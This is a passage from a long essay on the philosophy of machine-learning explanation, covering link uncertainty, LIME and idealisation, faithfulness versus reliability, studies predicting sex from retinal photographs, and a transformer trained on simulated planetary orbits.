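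Räz and Beisbart also object to the how-possibly explanations. Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but it doesn't suggest any way that schizophrenia might develop. Schelling's model at least contains a possible cause of segregation.

Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody fully understands why neural networks succeed on new cases. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels on training images at random, and the networks memorised them. With the correct labels, the same kinds of network do well on images they have never seen, and theorists have only partly explained the difference. A network may therefore be succeeding for the wrong reasons. Räz and Beisbart hope that theorems limiting a network's error, even in the worst case, would make this less likely.

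Such theorems would help less than they seem to, because they usually concern new cases from the same mix as the training data. The asthma rule worked well on such cases, but it was dangerous because the hospital was going to change how it treated patients.

Räz and Beisbart are more convincing when they say that opacity and link uncertainty aren't independent, as the ruler example shows. Sullivan comes close to accepting this in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a later reply to other critics. She writes that the central question is how to reduce link uncertainty, and which aspects of a model's workings people need to know to do so. On this view, opacity is a practical and potentially serious obstacle to gathering the right evidence.

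Boge and Mosig question whether a good link is enough for understanding. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is closely linked to a lot of good evidence, including about 170,000 known structures. It has helped scientists learn far more about the shapes of proteins, but not why proteins fold into them.

Sullivan could answer that this evidence links AlphaFold2 to the finished shapes and not to the process of folding, so link uncertainty is still high for questions about folding. That seems right, but it makes her thesis less surprising. Removing the uncertainty would take evidence about what makes proteins fold, and anyone who had that evidence would already have much of the explanation. Sullivan considers a similar worry and replies that a model can still help to explain things once the link is secure, and that even if scientists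 then discard the model, they never needed to know how it worked inside.

### Data without a mechanism

Philosophers call Schelling's checkerboard a toy model, meaning a very simple and unrealistic model of something in the world. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that neural networks work like toy models because both distort what they represent. The skin-cancer network, for example, takes only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the researchers had to resize the photographs. She argues that such distortions do no harm if people know how to translate the results back, as they can with a colour-inverted photograph. For the skin-cancer network, this translation takes two steps. An interpretability method turns the network's weights into recognisable features, and then someone connects those features to a claim about moles, such as that certain differences in pigment may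 indicate melanoma.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects the comparison with toy models and thinks Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models contribute to explanations. Jensen thinks these models have a solid connection to data, but that people don't know the causal mechanisms behind the relationships the models find, a gap she calls *mechanism uncertainty*. She therefore classes the models as *phenomenological models*, which, like Cartwright's phenomenological laws, describe what happens without explaining it. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) makes a similar comparison while discussing how far scientific theory shapes such models.

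Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show why explanations are valuable, and it is a good example of mechanism uncertainty. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a trial that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration of lemon juice in the 1790s. The link between lemons and recovery was very strong, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People were boiling the juice, storing it in copper or replacing the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the remedy less effective. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

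Jensen's description fits the face classifier better than Sullivan's does. Schelling started with a mechanism and needed data, while Wang and Kosinski had plenty of data and borrowed a mechanism from the hormone theory. Schelling's model left researchers to find out whether people really move for the reason he proposed, but with the face classifier they would first have to list the mechanisms that could produce the result, including grooming and camera angle, and then find ways to tell them apart.

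The disagreement is partly about the word "link," which Sullivan uses to include evidence about causes. Some doubts about the face study are also unrelated to mechanisms. For example, the result may not apply to gay people in general if those who are openly gay on dating sites differ from other gay people.

### What a model has learned, and why anyone wants to know

Florian Boge, who co-wrote *Put it to the Test*, had argued in 2022 that opacity has two dimensions. People may not know *how* a model works or *what* it has learned from the data. He holds that these are entirely separate questions, although some methods help with both.

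Boge and Mosig illustrate this with particle physics, where researchers train networks to pick out rare events in detector data. Researchers gave a network extra quantities calculated from the laws of physics, and its performance hardly improved. The quantities might have been useless, or the network might already have learned them. In other work, researchers statistically removed information about such quantities from the data, and performance collapsed. Together the results suggest that the network had learned the physics, but they don't show how it stored or calculated these quantities.

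One compromise in the dispute over Sullivan's argument is that dermatologists probably don't need to know how the skin-cancer network combines its inputs, but do need to know whether it has learned about the moles or about the rulers in the photos. Boge and Mosig similarly think that scientists need to know which features a model has picked up, but that Räz and Beisbart are wrong to require a general understanding of how it behaves.

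In a later essay, *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge asks why people want explanations of models that already work. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In Mayr's example, a warbler flew south on a particular day because cold air had arrived (the proximate cause) and because there is no food for it in winter (an ultimate cause). Similarly, people who explain a model have a proximate aim, which is to make some aspect of the model clear to somebody, and an ultimate aim, which depends on the setting.

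In medicine, the ultimate aim of explaining a model may be to save lives. Boge cites a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon whose patients had a 15% chance of dying and a robot whose patients had a 2% chance, though nobody knew how the robot operated. All but one person chose the human. Explaining the robot could save lives by persuading patients to accept it, even if they learned nothing about their disease. When a company uses a model to reject job applicants, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible for the decision. Boge argues that in science the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena.

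The distinction helps explain why the two classifiers seem so different. A clinic can use the skin-cancer network to find more cancers without any explanation of why melanomas look as they do. Wang and Kosinski wanted to learn about the origins of sexual orientation, and accurate prediction is only a first step toward that.

Boge describes three ways for scientists to get from a successful model to an understanding of the world:

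- They can explain how the model makes its predictions and adopt its method themselves.
- They can build a separate model that matches the predictions and also explains them, for instance by searching for a formula.
- They can learn directly from the model's outputs, without explaining the model.

He associates Sullivan with the last of these. He thinks it usually gives much weaker understanding, though it may lead to explanations later.

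### Explanations that are deliberately simplified

Scientists who take either of the first two routes need explanations of the model, and many of these explanations are only approximate. One common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, for example by greying out parts of a photograph, and records how the network classifies each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model shows which parts of the photograph mattered.

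Critics such as Rudin object that LIME rationalises the network's outputs rather than explaining them. Fleisher (2022) reconstructs their argument in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. LIME's linear model computes something different from the network, and its outputs don't always agree with the network's, so the critics conclude that it probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but points out that many good scientific models have them too.

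His main example is the ideal gas law:

pressure × volume = amount of gas × gas constant × temperature

The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C, the two give almost the same pressure in a 25-litre container, but in a half-litre container the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. People still learn something true about gases from the simpler law.

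Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and says that useful ones tend to do three things. They make a model simple enough to use. They show what doesn't matter, as the gas law does by leaving out attraction between molecules and LIME does by greying out part of a photograph. And they remove real influences that would hide the one of interest. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food, for example, may assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, to make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

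This is a good answer to the claim that approximate explanations are worthless in principle. In practice, LIME is weaker than the gas law, because engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, while people who use LIME often don't know when LIME does. Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare so far. His defence also concerns understanding of the model, so even a good simplified account of the face classifier is about the classifier rather than sexual orientation.

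### Perfect explanations of perfect models

Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this gap would remain even if nothing were approximate. They use three letters:

- *f* is the phenomenon, treated as a function from circumstances to outcomes.
- *h* is the model, which researchers have fitted to match *f*.
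- *g* is the explanation, which a method *E* produces from the model, so that *g* = *E*(*h*).

In these terms, a reliability check compares *h* with *f*, and a faithfulness check compares *g* with *h*. Neither uses any information about how *f* produces its outcomes. Now take two models that are right about everything:

*h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*

Suppose that *h*₁ works the way the phenomenon does, *h*₂ works differently, and each has a perfectly faithful explanation. Both models then get perfect marks for reliability, and both explanations for faithfulness. Any rule for combining the marks must produce the same result for both, even though only the explanation of *h*₁ describes how the phenomenon works. A scientist who happened to have *h*₁ would believe something true only by luck.

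For example, suppose somebody puts one coin in a jar on the first day, two on the second, three on the third and so on. One model adds up the daily amounts. Another multiplies the number of days by the next whole number and halves the result. Both correctly give 210 coins on day 20. A faithful explanation of the second model would mention halving, although filling the jar doesn't involve halving anything. The difference matters if the person forgets day 10 and otherwise carries on as before. Someone who knows about the daily deposits can work out that there will be 200 coins on day 20, but the halving formula still gives 210.

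Oh and Jin also discuss two more realistic cases, both from a study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Relevance maps highlighted parts of the lungs and the markers that radiographers add to show left and right. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the networks could use the markers to tell them apart. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful to what the networks used, but people needed to know where the images came from to see that the markers were irrelevant to the disease.

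Testing at new hospitals exposed the model's reliance on markers because their correlation with the diagnosis didn't hold there. Reliance on how a patient is positioned for the X-ray may be harder to expose, because some aspects of positioning correlated with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. Suppose that correlation holds everywhere, and compare a model that uses the lungs with one that uses the positioning.

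| Patient | Model that uses the lungs | Model that uses the position |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Sick | Healthy |

Only the patient in the last row can distinguish the models, and by assumption no such patient appears in ordinary records. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions every patient the same way, and to do either they would first need to suspect that position matters. McCormick (2026) makes the general point in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships in the available data, so good predictions and a coherent explanation are weak evidence for any one of them.

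Researchers could try to avoid the problem by building known causes into the model, so that it must follow the right steps. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the researchers, not the model. The model could also carry out each step very differently from how nature does.

The argument is sound, but it is about what reliability and faithfulness can establish on their own. They can still provide some evidence. Suppose a faithful map highlights a faint pattern that nobody recognises. It could be a sign of disease, an effect of the patient's position or a trace of the hospital's equipment, and all three seem equally likely. If the model then does just as well at hospitals with different equipment, that rules out the equipment, and the chance that the pattern is a sign of disease rises from a third to a half. More tests of that kind might never distinguish between the remaining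 two explanations, but the first test was still worth doing. The problem isn't special to neural networks, because scientists also accept theories that have unknown rivals with the same predictions.

### What outside evidence would have to show

Oh and Jin list several possible kinds of support for a claim about the phenomenon, including independent theory, similar findings in systems already understood, and experiments on the phenomenon itself. They leave open how strong this support must be. To support the hormone interpretation of the face classifier, researchers would need evidence for at least three claims.

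The first possible explanation is that the model relies on the shape of the face. Researchers could test this by photographing gay and straight volunteers with the same camera, angle and lighting, without glasses or make-up and with their hair covered. If the model did no better than chance on these pictures, grooming and photography would be the likely explanation of the original result. If it still did well, face shape would become a more plausible explanation, though differences in expression or weight might also be responsible.

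Researchers would then need to show that prenatal hormones produce those differences in shape, and that the same hormones influence sexual orientation. Changing a foetus's hormones to find out would be unethical, so researchers would have to follow people whose exposure differed for other reasons. The 91% figure has no direct bearing on either claim, because the model could have reached it even if gay and straight men differed only in how they took selfies.

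Much less evidence is missing for the skin-cancer classifier. Biopsies have already connected the appearance of moles with cancer, so the main task is to check that the network bases its output on the mole. Researchers could crop out everything else, or add a ruler to pictures of healthy moles and see whether the output changed. Confirming that the network uses the mole would be enough for a doctor deciding whom to test. Someone who wanted to know why melanomas look different would still have to study how the cancer grows.

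In practice, Sullivan would ask for almost exactly the same evidence as Oh and Jin. She holds that most machine-learning models suggest possible explanations, which further research then has to confirm. Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't establish a how-actually explanation by themselves. They are stricter than Sullivan about how-possibly explanations, because they think even a candidate hypothesis needs some support from outside the model. But they accept that a hypothesis can qualify because it is empirically testable, as the hormone hypothesis is.

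Sullivan and her critics would differ over what to do first. If she is right, research on how networks work can usually wait while scientists study the phenomenon. That may be reasonable when they already have a good idea of what the network uses, as with moles. It is harder when nobody knows, as when researchers looked for outside evidence about a network that tells people's sex from retinal photographs. Waiting would be a mistake with the face classifier, because finding out whether it relied on jaws or glasses would show whether there was any reason to measure hormones.

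## Telling sex from photographs of the retina

Researchers have used relevance maps of retinal photographs to form hypotheses, which they then tested on new data. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it taken through the pupil, called a fundus photograph, shows its blood vessels, the pale optic disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, a tiny pit that gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists have examined the back of the eye since the mid-1800s, but they never learned to tell a patient's sex from it.

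Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues showed in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018) that neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. They trained the networks at Google on photographs of 284,335 patients, mainly to look for signs of heart disease. Some results were modest, such as an AUC of 0.71 for telling smokers from non-smokers, but the AUC for sex was 0.97 in two separate test groups, one of British volunteers and one of American patients, most of whom had diabetes.

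The AUC is a share of pairs, as it was for the pneumonia models. Here it is the share of man-woman pairs in which the man's photograph gets the higher "male" score. Suppose three men's photographs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three women's score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The man's score is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means getting about 91% of single photographs right.

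Poplin and colleagues also drew relevance maps. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for sex without knowing what the maps were meant to explain. They agreed that 78% highlighted the optic disc and 71% the blood vessels, while half highlighted nothing specific. But the maps came from a smaller, weaker network than the ones that scored 0.97. Every eye also has an optic disc, so highlighting it doesn't show which of its features differ by sex. *Learning from small data* gives another reason for caution. Networks that got a person's sex wrong often still produced a map for the correct sex that highlighted sensible parts of the eye.

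### Photographs from other hospitals

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that the result had captivated many ophthalmologists but that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close to replicating it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They were clinicians who wrote no code and instead gave an automated Google service about 174,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their network had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of new Biobank photographs correctly.

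The network's accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs of 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The fall came almost entirely from the 108 patients with disease at the fovea, for whom the network was right 69.4% of the time. It was right 85.4% of the time for the other 144, nearly as often as on the Biobank photographs.

Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses the fovea. That is a reasonable guess, but the network had trained mostly on healthy eyes, so it might do badly on any eye that looks unusual. Covering the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes would be a more direct test. The network can't be relying only on fine detail, because it still identified sex correctly in 77% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read.

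Performance also depends on the patients. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a mixed group of hospital patients and got an AUC of only 0.80 from fundus photographs.

### From relevance maps to five tested differences

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out how male and female retinas differ in photographs, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They used explanation tools only as a source of hypotheses, and kept separate sets of photographs for suggesting, exploring and verifying those hypotheses.

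They first trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Poplin and colleagues had used about 540 times as many photographs. The network's AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from Vancouver and 0.66 on new ones from a public collection. An identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

They then drew relevance maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and to some extent the fovea in both sexes. They learned more from feature visualisation, in which a computer gradually alters a picture to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper, while the discs in the female versions faded. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the thick vessels appeared in the male pictures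 even when the computer started from random noise.

The researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses from these pictures, four about the disc and its surroundings and ten about the vessels. Each was about something measurable, such as the area of the disc or the number of vessel branches. On 100 new photographs, nine of the measurements differed between the sexes in the expected direction. (A tenth, vessel area near the fovea, also passed the threshold in their results but doesn't appear in the retest.) The researchers measured the nine again on 400 more photographs, and five of the differences held.

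The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations. One of the measures is the number of nodes, the points where lines in a tracing of the vessels meet or end. Male eyes in the final set had 349 nodes on average, and female eyes had 333. The standard deviation was about 56, so the effect size is 17/56, or 0.30.

| In male eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Held? |
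|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel area, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel area, lower quadrant on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
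| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel area, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference shrank on the larger set, and the difference in branches fell to a quarter of its original size. This usually happens when people select results from a small sample, because chance has often exaggerated the differences that look big enough to keep. If the team had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have reported nine differences, most of them fairly large.

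The five that held are not equally secure. The reported probabilities fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible, since the researchers had predicted the directions, but the total length and the quadrant would have narrowly missed significance under two-sided tests. The 500 photographs in the last two phases all came from one hospital, and seem to have come from only 367 people. A person's two eyes resemble each other, so the photographs provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

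Delavari and colleagues also didn't test whether their network relied on the five differences. They could have darkened the ring around the disc in a photograph and checked whether the output moved towards "male". They established a fact about eyes that would be true even if the network had used something else.

Most of the team went on to study people whose diabetes had damaged the retina. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and trained networks that reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The maps highlighted the central retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling at the centre of the retina, and men to the growth of abnormal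 new vessels. This time they did not test their hypothesis, and given what happened to four of the nine earlier differences, doctors would be unwise to act on it yet.

### Teaching people to see the differences

In the 2023 study, 26 ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of photographs, with one of a man's eye and one of a woman's in each pair, and tried to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the newly found differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. In a further round of 100 pairs without feedback, they got 65.9% right.

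A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did just as well, improving from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sexing day-old chicks, a job that was supposed to take years to learn. Beginners soon matched the professionals after researchers pointed out one simple feature. The hard part may be finding the right feature, and years of looking at retinas for other reasons don't help with that.

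The study had no group that practised with the correct answers but without the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. Both groups also did better during practice (74% and 80%) than afterwards, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier. But the participants could say what they had been told to look for, unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts. Other researchers can measure the same features and dispute the descriptions.

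### How much the five differences explain

If the five measurements are independent of one another, and each follows bell curves of equal width in men and women, their effect sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined effect size = √(0.299² + 0.272² + 0.243² + 0.206² + 0.194²) ≈ 0.55

Under the same assumptions, an effect size can be converted into an AUC:

AUC = Φ(effect size/√2)

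Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Here, Φ(0.39) is about 0.65. The table compares this with the networks by inverting the second formula.

| | AUC | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| The five differences together (calculated) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Network that suggested them, public photographs | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Network that suggested them, Vancouver photographs | 0.73 | 0.86 |
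| Network built by clinicians without code | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Google's networks of 2017 | 0.97 | 2.7 |

So the five differences could account for much of the small network's performance, but for very little of the 0.97 result that first made people curious. Reaching 0.97 would take well over 100 independent differences of the same average strength.

People's scores after training fit the calculation well. An AUC is the share of pairs that a network gets right, so it can be compared directly with the ophthalmologists' 66%. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people had picked up all the knowledge in the network. That may overstate what people learned, since the network scored higher than 66% on photographs from Vancouver.

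The independence assumption is wrong, because nodes, branches and total length all describe the same vessels, and an eye with more branches will nearly always have more nodes. If all four vessel measurements amounted to a single difference with an effect size of 0.30, adding the darker ring would raise the effect size to only 0.39, for an AUC of 0.61. But overlapping measurements can also do better than independent ones if the sexes differ in how the measurements relate, such as in the number of branches for a given length. The tracing software also makes errors, so a network might measure the same differences more accurately. None of these corrections is likely to close a gap this large.

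Researchers who measured eyes by conventional methods have got further. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, combined 42 measurements from each of 1,653 healthy eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima. Most were colour readings at nine points, and the rest described the angles of the vessels, the position of the fovea and the shape of the disc. A simple regression on these gave an AUC of about 0.80, which they report as an accuracy of 80.4%. This is equivalent to an effect size of 1.2. Relevance maps played a small part, as the team took a reading at the fovea because earlier maps had highlighted it.

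In studies by Yamashita and colleagues, the area around the disc was greener in women. This supports one of the five differences, the brighter ring that Delavari and colleagues found in women. Green counts for most when software turns a colour photograph grey, so a greener ring would come out brighter. But Yamashita and colleagues don't think they have explained the networks' success. They write that the features responsible "remain elusive", even after attention maps and quantitative analysis.

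### What counterfactual images add

A relevance map can highlight the optic disc without showing whether its size, colour or edge affected a network's output. A counterfactual image is a photograph that a computer has altered to change that output, so a viewer can see what changed in the photograph.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, made such images for a sex classifier with an AUC of 0.94. They trained a second network to generate realistic copies of retinal photographs that the classifier would score about the same as the originals. This network had thousands of internal settings that controlled how the picture looked. The researchers turned each setting up and down, measured how much the classifier's output changed, and kept roughly the ten that changed it most. A panel of doctors, engineers and social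 scientists then examined some of the altered pictures.

The panel discussed one such change, in which the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, became more visible and the output moved towards "male". Earlier research had suggested the reverse. The panel wondered whether the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigment.

In Lang and colleagues' terms, a relevance map shows "where" and a counterfactual image shows "what", while the experts supply hypotheses about "why". The counterfactual image improves on the map because altering a picture and watching the output is an experiment on the network. But this is like turning a barometer's needle by hand, and it doesn't show what altering the eye would do. Another of their networks estimated from photographs of the front of the eye whether a person had low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen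 in the blood. Thicker eyeliner raised the estimate. The panel attributed this to women being more likely than men both to have low haemoglobin and to wear eyeliner.

The experts couldn't describe some of the changes in the images, and a generator can also produce unrealistic eyes. Newer generators have made the images more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) altered fundus photographs to add or remove signs of diabetic eye disease, and experts could not tell the results from real photographs. But a realistic image can still misrepresent what the classifier uses, because a generator that has learned which signs of disease usually occur together might add one that the classifier ignores.

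Lang and colleagues explained a strong network but didn't test their finding on new eyes. Delavari and colleagues did test their findings, but the network they explained was weak. An obvious next step would be to measure the choroid's visibility in new photographs of men and women, then calculate how much of the 0.94 it accounts for.

### Why male and female retinas might differ

The 2023 study gave ophthalmologists differences they can see, describe and look for in new patients. This reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, because the evidence comes from eyes as well as from the network. The study doesn't explain why men's vessels should have more branches.

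Part of the answer may be that men have longer eyes, by about half a millimetre, or 2%, on average. A camera that takes in a fixed angle covers about 4% more retina in an eye that is 2% longer, and everything in the picture looks about 2% smaller. The picture should therefore show about 4% more branches but only about 2% more total vessel length, because each vessel looks shorter. The vessels also look narrower, so the share of the picture they cover should stay the same. Delavari and colleagues found 5% more branches in male eyes, 2% more length and no difference in the share covered. They adjusted some of their measurements for scale, but apparently not the branches or the length.

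This arithmetic is rough and the match may be luck, but if it holds, the photographs would be showing more of men's vessels, which wouldn't actually branch more than women's. Researchers could check by comparing men and women whose eyes are the same length. Yamashita and colleagues have already found that among men and among women, people with longer eyes have more typically male retinas. Eye length might also explain the visible choroid, because a long eye stretches and thins the tissue in front of it.

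It probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, Ito, Endo and colleagues (2026) examined 297 normal eyes with scans that measure depth, and found that women's retinas were thinner than men's in all nine regions measured, even after adjusting for the length of the eye. Munk and colleagues got an AUC of 0.90 from three-dimensional scans and 0.80 from photographs, which would make sense if thickness helps to distinguish the sexes. Ito and colleagues found no difference between the sexes in the density of small blood vessels near the fovea, and they leave the biological mechanisms to further research.

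Yamashita and colleagues suggest sex hormones as the explanation. In a group of children they followed, retinal measurements predicted sex with 56% accuracy at age eight and a half and 73% at eleven and a half, by which time puberty has often begun. This timing fits their suggestion, but nobody has compared the retinal measurements with hormone levels.

Yamashita and colleagues' study of Kumejima shows how easily the hormone explanation can be adjusted to fit an unexpected result. Female hormones seem to protect against high blood pressure, so women with more typically female retinas should have had less of it. But among women over 50, those with more typically female retinas had more. The researchers propose that high hormone levels had protected these women until menopause and then stopped. They call this hypothetical, and when they analysed sex, age and illness together, only sex was related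 to how female a retina looked. A better test would be to follow the same children through puberty, measuring their hormones and photographing their retinas.

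## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction and the law of gravitation

Nobody knows why male and female retinas differ, so researchers can't check whether a network that tells them apart has learned the reason. Planetary orbits allow that check because physicists have known the principle behind them, the law of gravitation, since Isaac Newton published it in 1687. Several groups have therefore trained models on orbits and looked for that law in what the models learned.

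### From Kepler's laws to Newton's

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out three laws from Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions:

- Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the sun at one focus (one of two points inside the ellipse that fix its shape).
- The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when it is closest to the sun.
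- The square of the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun.

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as Earth. The cube of 1.524 is 3.54, and the square root of 3.54 is 1.88, which matches the 1.88 years Mars takes to orbit the sun.

These laws only describe orbits. Newton's second law of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration, applies to anything that moves. By his law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *M* and *m* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a fixed number.

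Kepler's third law follows from these two in a few lines if the orbit is a circle. A planet that goes round the sun in time *T* covers a distance of 2π*r*, so its speed is *v* = 2π*r*/*T*. Anything moving steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*, which here equals 4π²*r*/*T*². Multiplying by the planet's mass gives the force it needs, and gravity supplies that force:

*GMm*/*r*² = 4π²*mr*/*T*²

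The planet's mass *m* cancels, and rearranging gives Kepler's law:

*T*² = (4π²/*GM*) × *r*³

The derivation shows why the distance is cubed. If gravity weakened in proportion to distance rather than to its square, *T* would be proportional to *r*. The derivation also shows that the constant depends on the mass at the centre, so astronomers can use the law to calculate a body's mass from the orbits around it. Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits Jupiter at 0.0126 times the Earth's distance from the sun and takes 0.0457 years to complete an orbit. Dividing the cube of the distance by the square of the time gives 0.00096, compared with 1 for planets orbiting the sun, so Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass.

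The law of gravitation also shows where Kepler's law fails. The planet pulls on the sun too, so a fuller calculation replaces the sun's mass *M* with *M* + *m*, where *m* is the planet's mass. This shortens Jupiter's calculated year by only 0.05%, but it shortens the calculated period of two stars of equal mass orbiting each other by 29%.

The same law covers falling bodies. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller than the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0027. Calculating the Moon's acceleration from its distance and period, using 4π²*r*/*T*², also gives 0.0027.

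Newton's laws also let us predict how a push would change a planet's orbit. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres a second. If something sped it up to more than about 42, it would escape the sun on a path that is not an ellipse. Kepler's laws don't include forces. An astronomer who relied on them could correctly guess that a planet would settle into a new ellipse after a gentle push, but the laws give no reason to expect this.

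Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, class Kepler's laws as phenomenological and Newton's theory as based on principles. They add that Kepler would have disagreed, because he was looking for physical causes and called his work "celestial physics".

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits well, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word, which gave 20 billion words of training data. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

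The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of examples of a new task. They reasoned that someone who knows Newtonian mechanics needs only a few examples to work out the forces on a planet. For each of the eight planets in our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbit. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple comparison method, which had the true masses, positions and velocities, predicted the forces well from the same number of examples.

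In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form. The user supplies variables and operations, such as adding and multiplying. The program combines them at random, alters and recombines the results, and keeps the formulas that fit best for their length.

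Given the planets' distances and periods, for example, such a program might try *T* = *r*, *T* = *r* × *r* and *T* = *r* × √*r*. For Jupiter, at a distance of 5.20, these give 5.2, 27.0 and 11.9 years, and the last is right. A longer formula might fit the errors of measurement slightly better, but the program penalizes it for its length. The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows rapidly with their length. Ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten. Vinuesa and colleagues describe a second kind of symbolic regression, in which the user supplies a library of possible terms and the computer keeps as few of them as it can.

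Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five random samples of systems, calling each sample a galaxy. The correct answer was *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ is the planet's mass and *m*₂ is the sun's.

| Sample | Formula for the network's predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)) |
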